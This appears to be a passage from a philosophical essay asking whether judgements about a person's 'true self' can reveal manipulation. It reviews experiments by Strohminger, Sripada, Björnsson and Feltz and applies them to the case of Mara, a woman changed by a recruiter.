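A person who judges what her true self would endorse may be flattering herself. In *The "true self," more complex, more social*, a comment published by the International Cognition & Culture Institute, Gloria Origgi suggests that the idea of a true self serves to protect a person's reputation. We may behave badly, but we want others to believe that we are good underneath. Another commentator, Ophelia Deroy, wonders whether the belief in a good true self is just a form of people's general tendency to think themselves better than average.

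*Nina Strohminger's response* answers that people are just as generous about the true selves of others as they are about their own. Someone who credits a stranger's reform to the stranger's true self gains nothing by it. De Freitas and colleagues describe an even clearer case, in which people who read about a nation with both good and bad laws tended to think the good ones reflected its true essence. They suspect that the belief in a good true self comes from a broader habit of attributing hidden essences to things.

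This shows that self-flattery can't be the whole explanation, but it may still add something when people judge themselves. The supplementary materials for *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, a set of experiments on inner conflict, report a comparison with about 1,200 participants. They imagined that they or someone else felt torn about an action, which was either neutral, like buying a sandwich, or wrong, like stealing one. They then rated how far the person truly preferred to do it, on a scale where 4 meant no true preference either way:

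| Person in the story | Neutral action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else | 3.94 | 2.95 |
| The participant | 4.03 | 2.31 |

Participants thought that other people didn't truly want to do wrong, and were even surer of this about themselves. In this experiment, values influenced first-person judgements more than judgements about others. The participants were imagining themselves in invented situations, so the result doesn't show how they would judge a real change in their lives. But it doesn't support the hope that the bias disappears when people judge themselves.

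The same experiment suggests that many people don't know which rule they are using. The researchers varied whether the person's gut feeling or careful thought favoured the action. Whichever of the two favoured the wrong action, participants more often said that the other revealed what the person really wanted. Only about a third explained their answer by saying that it was the right thing to do. When the researchers asked 200 other people for a general rule, 56% said that gut feeling reveals true preferences and 30% said careful thought. Only 11.5% said that a true preference is whatever is good or right, although that rule best fits the first group's answers.

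Strohminger is open to a more modest idea of the true self. If we set aside what other people project onto Pierpont, his own sense of who he is may reflect something stable, such as his personal values. Strohminger would then prefer to drop the name "true self", because it suggests a hidden reality that someone could uncover.

This version is more plausible, but it has the same problem as before. If Mara's true self consists of her values, the recruiter may have supplied them. The review by Strohminger and colleagues gives a reason to expect that she wouldn't notice. People tend to see a change for the better as a discovery of what was there all along. If the recruiter taught Mara to admire obedience, she would therefore see her own obedience as something she had discovered about herself. She could sincerely report that she had always been obedient, much as people misremember their past opinions.

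#### A concept can be useful and still depend on values

Jarrett's title goes on to call the true self a useful psychological concept, since it helps explain what people do. For example, people give less blame for a bad act driven by strong emotion, but no less praise for a good one, presumably because they think that only the good act came from the person's true self. Strohminger and colleagues give other examples. People are reluctant to take a pill that would change their kindness, but quite willing to take one that would improve their concentration. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia, which mainly affects moral behaviour, are more likely than relatives of patients with Alzheimer's disease to say that the patient has changed "deep down".

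So we can use the idea of a true self to learn which changes people care about most. That could be a good reason for the recruiter to warn Mara before trying to change her moral outlook, but not her taste in music. The idea is less useful as evidence about what he did. Belief in a true self can explain how people behave without being true, just as belief in luck explains a good deal of behaviour without showing that some people are lucky.

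A defender might point out that a word can depend on values and still have clear uses. "Healthy" partly means being in a good condition, yet doctors usually agree about who is healthy, because hardly anyone wants to be breathless or in pain. Where people share values, they may also agree about the true self, as the families of dementia patients seem to. Mara's family and her new community disagree about the values that matter here, so the concept works worst in cases like hers.

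### How people judge a manipulated killer

Even if the true self is a poor guide, people might be relying on it when they decide whether someone was manipulated. The best evidence comes from experiments on free will. Compatibilists think that people can act freely even if earlier causes determined everything they do, and incompatibilists disagree. Both usually agree that a thoroughly manipulated person is less free. Incompatibilists say this is because such people aren't the ultimate source of their actions, while compatibilists look for some particular damage, such as false information or an action that conflicts with the person's "deep self", which is what philosophers call the lasting values and commitments that an action must express to be fully the agent's own.

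Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, gave 240 people a story about a man called Bill, who hates a Mrs White. Bill thinks calmly about his own values, decides to kill her, does so, and afterwards endorses what he did wholeheartedly. The story then introduces Dr. Z, an expert in indoctrination who also hates Mrs White. He plans to take a baby boy from an orphanage and script every major event of the boy's life so that the boy grows up wanting to kill her. Dr. Z has done this with five other children, and each one killed the intended victim.

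Half the participants read that Dr. Z carried out the plan on Bill, who never found out. The others read that another family adopted Bill at the last minute, and that he came to hate Mrs White anyway, by chance. In both versions, Bill has the same murderous desire and approves of it on reflection.

Participants then rated how far they agreed with nine statements. Three were about Bill's free will, control and moral responsibility. Three described damaged information, for instance that he had false beliefs about Mrs White or had never learned why killing is wrong. The other three described conflict with his deep self, for instance that the killing didn't reflect who he truly was.

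When Bill's hatred arose by chance, 91% agreed that he killed of his own free will. When Dr. Z had raised him, 36% did.

#### The path analysis

Sripada used a path analysis, which divides the effect of one thing on another into separate routes, to find out why the two endings had such different effects. Dr. Z's involvement could lower people's ratings of Bill's freedom by making them think that his information was damaged, by making them think that he had acted against his deep self, or by the first judgement leading to the second. It could also lower the ratings directly, without going through either judgement. Sripada expected a large direct effect if incompatibilists were right, because the statements didn't measure whether Bill was the ultimate source of his desires.

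The indirect routes, through what participants thought about Bill's information and deep self, accounted for 82% of the effect of the ending they read. Once Sripada controlled for those judgements, the ending had no statistically significant effect.

In a second study, 120 people read the version in which Dr. Z raised Bill, with an added paragraph saying that Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White, and had core values that permitted killing her. This time 66% agreed that he killed of his own free will, which fits the idea that people had earlier worried about damage to his mind.

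It is less clear that they had been worried about his deep self. When Dr. Z had raised Bill in the first study, average agreement was 63% with the statements about damaged information but only 38% with those about the deep self. The extra paragraph cut the first figure to 30% and the second only to 32%, so it may have worked mostly by removing doubts about what Bill knew.

#### Which judgement comes first

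A path analysis can't by itself show which variable causes which. Suppose heavy snow stops the trains, so fewer people reach the office. Someone who guessed the order wrongly could enter the empty office as a step between the snow and the stopped trains. The analysis might then seem to show that empty offices explain much of the train disruption, because offices are emptiest on the days when the most trains stop.

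In *Outsourcing the deep self*, Björnsson suspected that something similar had happened here. People who already thought Bill wasn't to blame might have been readier to agree that the "real Bill" didn't want to kill anyone. In that case, their judgement about his deep self would result from their judgement about his responsibility.

Björnsson also objected to the wording. One of Sripada's statements was that the real Bill did not truly want to kill Mrs White, and that he killed her only because Dr. Z wanted him to. Another was that Dr. Z constrained him. Someone could agree with either simply because they thought Dr. Z was the ultimate cause of the killing, which is the incompatibilists' explanation.

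Björnsson first reanalysed Sripada's published data. Sripada had assumed that judgements about the deep self come before judgements about free will, and models with that order fitted better than models with the reverse order. But models that included a direct effect of manipulation fitted much better than models without one, which counts against Sripada's main conclusion.

Björnsson then ran a new experiment with the same story and reworded statements that no longer mentioned Dr. Z. He replaced the statement about control with one about whether Bill deserved punishment, and added one saying that factors outside Bill's control ultimately explained the killing. After he excluded people who misread the story, 301 participants remained. Their average agreement, from 1 to 7, was:

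| Statements | Dr. Z raised Bill | Bill's hatred arose by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Free will, responsibility and deserved punishment | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| Damaged information | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Conflict with the deep self | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Ultimate explanation outside his control | 4.9 | 2.1 |

With the new wording, 43% of the effect in Sripada's own model was direct, and this time the direct effect was highly significant. Björnsson then compared many possible causal orders. In the best models, judgements about the deep self came after judgements about free will and control, or had no effect on them. By his calculation, the data favoured these models over the best model with Sripada's order by odds of roughly 100 to 1.

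These odds need some caution because Björnsson measured all the judgements at about the same time and inferred their order from how well different models fitted. His computer search couldn't examine every possible model. Compatibilists could read the statement about outside factors in a way that fits their own view. Still, much of Sripada's result disappeared when Björnsson corrected an obvious fault in the wording.

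If Björnsson is right, the true self that ordinary people have in mind depends partly on where the person's values came from, not only on what is inside the person (hence "outsourcing" in his title). That makes judgements about the true self circular as evidence of manipulation, because they depend partly on a belief about the source of the values, which is what an assessor is trying to find out. Mara's mother may say "that isn't really Mara" because she has already decided that the recruiter is to blame. An assessor who then treats her remark as a further reason to blame him counts the same suspicion twice.

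Neither experiment is a perfect guide to Mara's case. Dr. Z began when Bill was a baby, so there was never an earlier Bill with other values. When participants said that the real Bill didn't want to kill, they had to imagine such a person. Mara was in her twenties when she met the recruiter, so her mother can compare her with the person she remembers.

### Whether it matters that somebody planned it

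In one of Sripada's two endings, Dr. Z deliberately caused Bill's hatred and controlled his whole upbringing. In the other, Dr. Z had the same plan but never carried it out, and Bill grew up in an ordinary family. People might excuse Bill in the first ending because someone shaped him on purpose, because of his upbringing, or because of both, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

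Adam Feltz's 2013 experiments, which Björnsson cites, come closer to doing so. Some participants read about an agent whom other people had deliberately shaped by indirect means, and others read about an agent shaped by his culture. In both stories, the influence fully determined what the agent did. Participants rated the agent's free will on a scale from 1 to 7, with an average of 4.28 in the first case and 4.91 in the second. Deliberate shaping therefore seems to reduce perceived freedom somewhat more than an equally powerful culture does. But the difference is much smaller than the one between Sripada's two endings, where agreement fell from 91% to 36%, so people may excuse the agent in large part because they think something outside him made him what he is.

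Philosophers disagree about how to interpret this extra effect. Feltz took it to show that manipulation differs in a relevant way from ordinary causes. Some compatibilists might agree and say that another person's deliberate interference reduces responsibility in its own right. Björnsson cites Waller for this possibility. An incompatibilist can reply that a schemer merely makes it more obvious that the agent isn't the ultimate source of his actions, and that the same is true, though less obvious, of an agent shaped by his culture.

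Intention might matter in a different way to whether Mara was manipulated. A recruiter who planned the silences did something worse than a moody friend who sulked, even if both had the same effect on her. That is a judgement about the recruiter, whereas these experiments measure judgements about the person he influenced. Sripada did ask participants how much they blamed Dr. Z, but left the answers out of the analysis.

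Researchers could test the connection more directly with stories like Mara's, varying whether a woman joins or leaves a religious community and whether the person who influences her uses honest conversation or planned silences. Religious and secular participants would say whether the influence was undue and whether the change reflected her true self. If answers about the true self depended on the direction of the change and the participant's own faith, but hardly at all on the method, those answers would be useless for detecting manipulation. If they depended mainly on the method, researchers would still need to find out whether participants had judged the method first.

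In the meantime, an assessor can ask Mara's mother what she observed that led to her verdict. She may remember that Mara used to ring her grandmother every Sunday, and that the calls stopped the week the recruiter described them as a distraction. A monk and an atheist could both check the dates of the calls against the phone records, even if they disagree about the value of a life of prayer.
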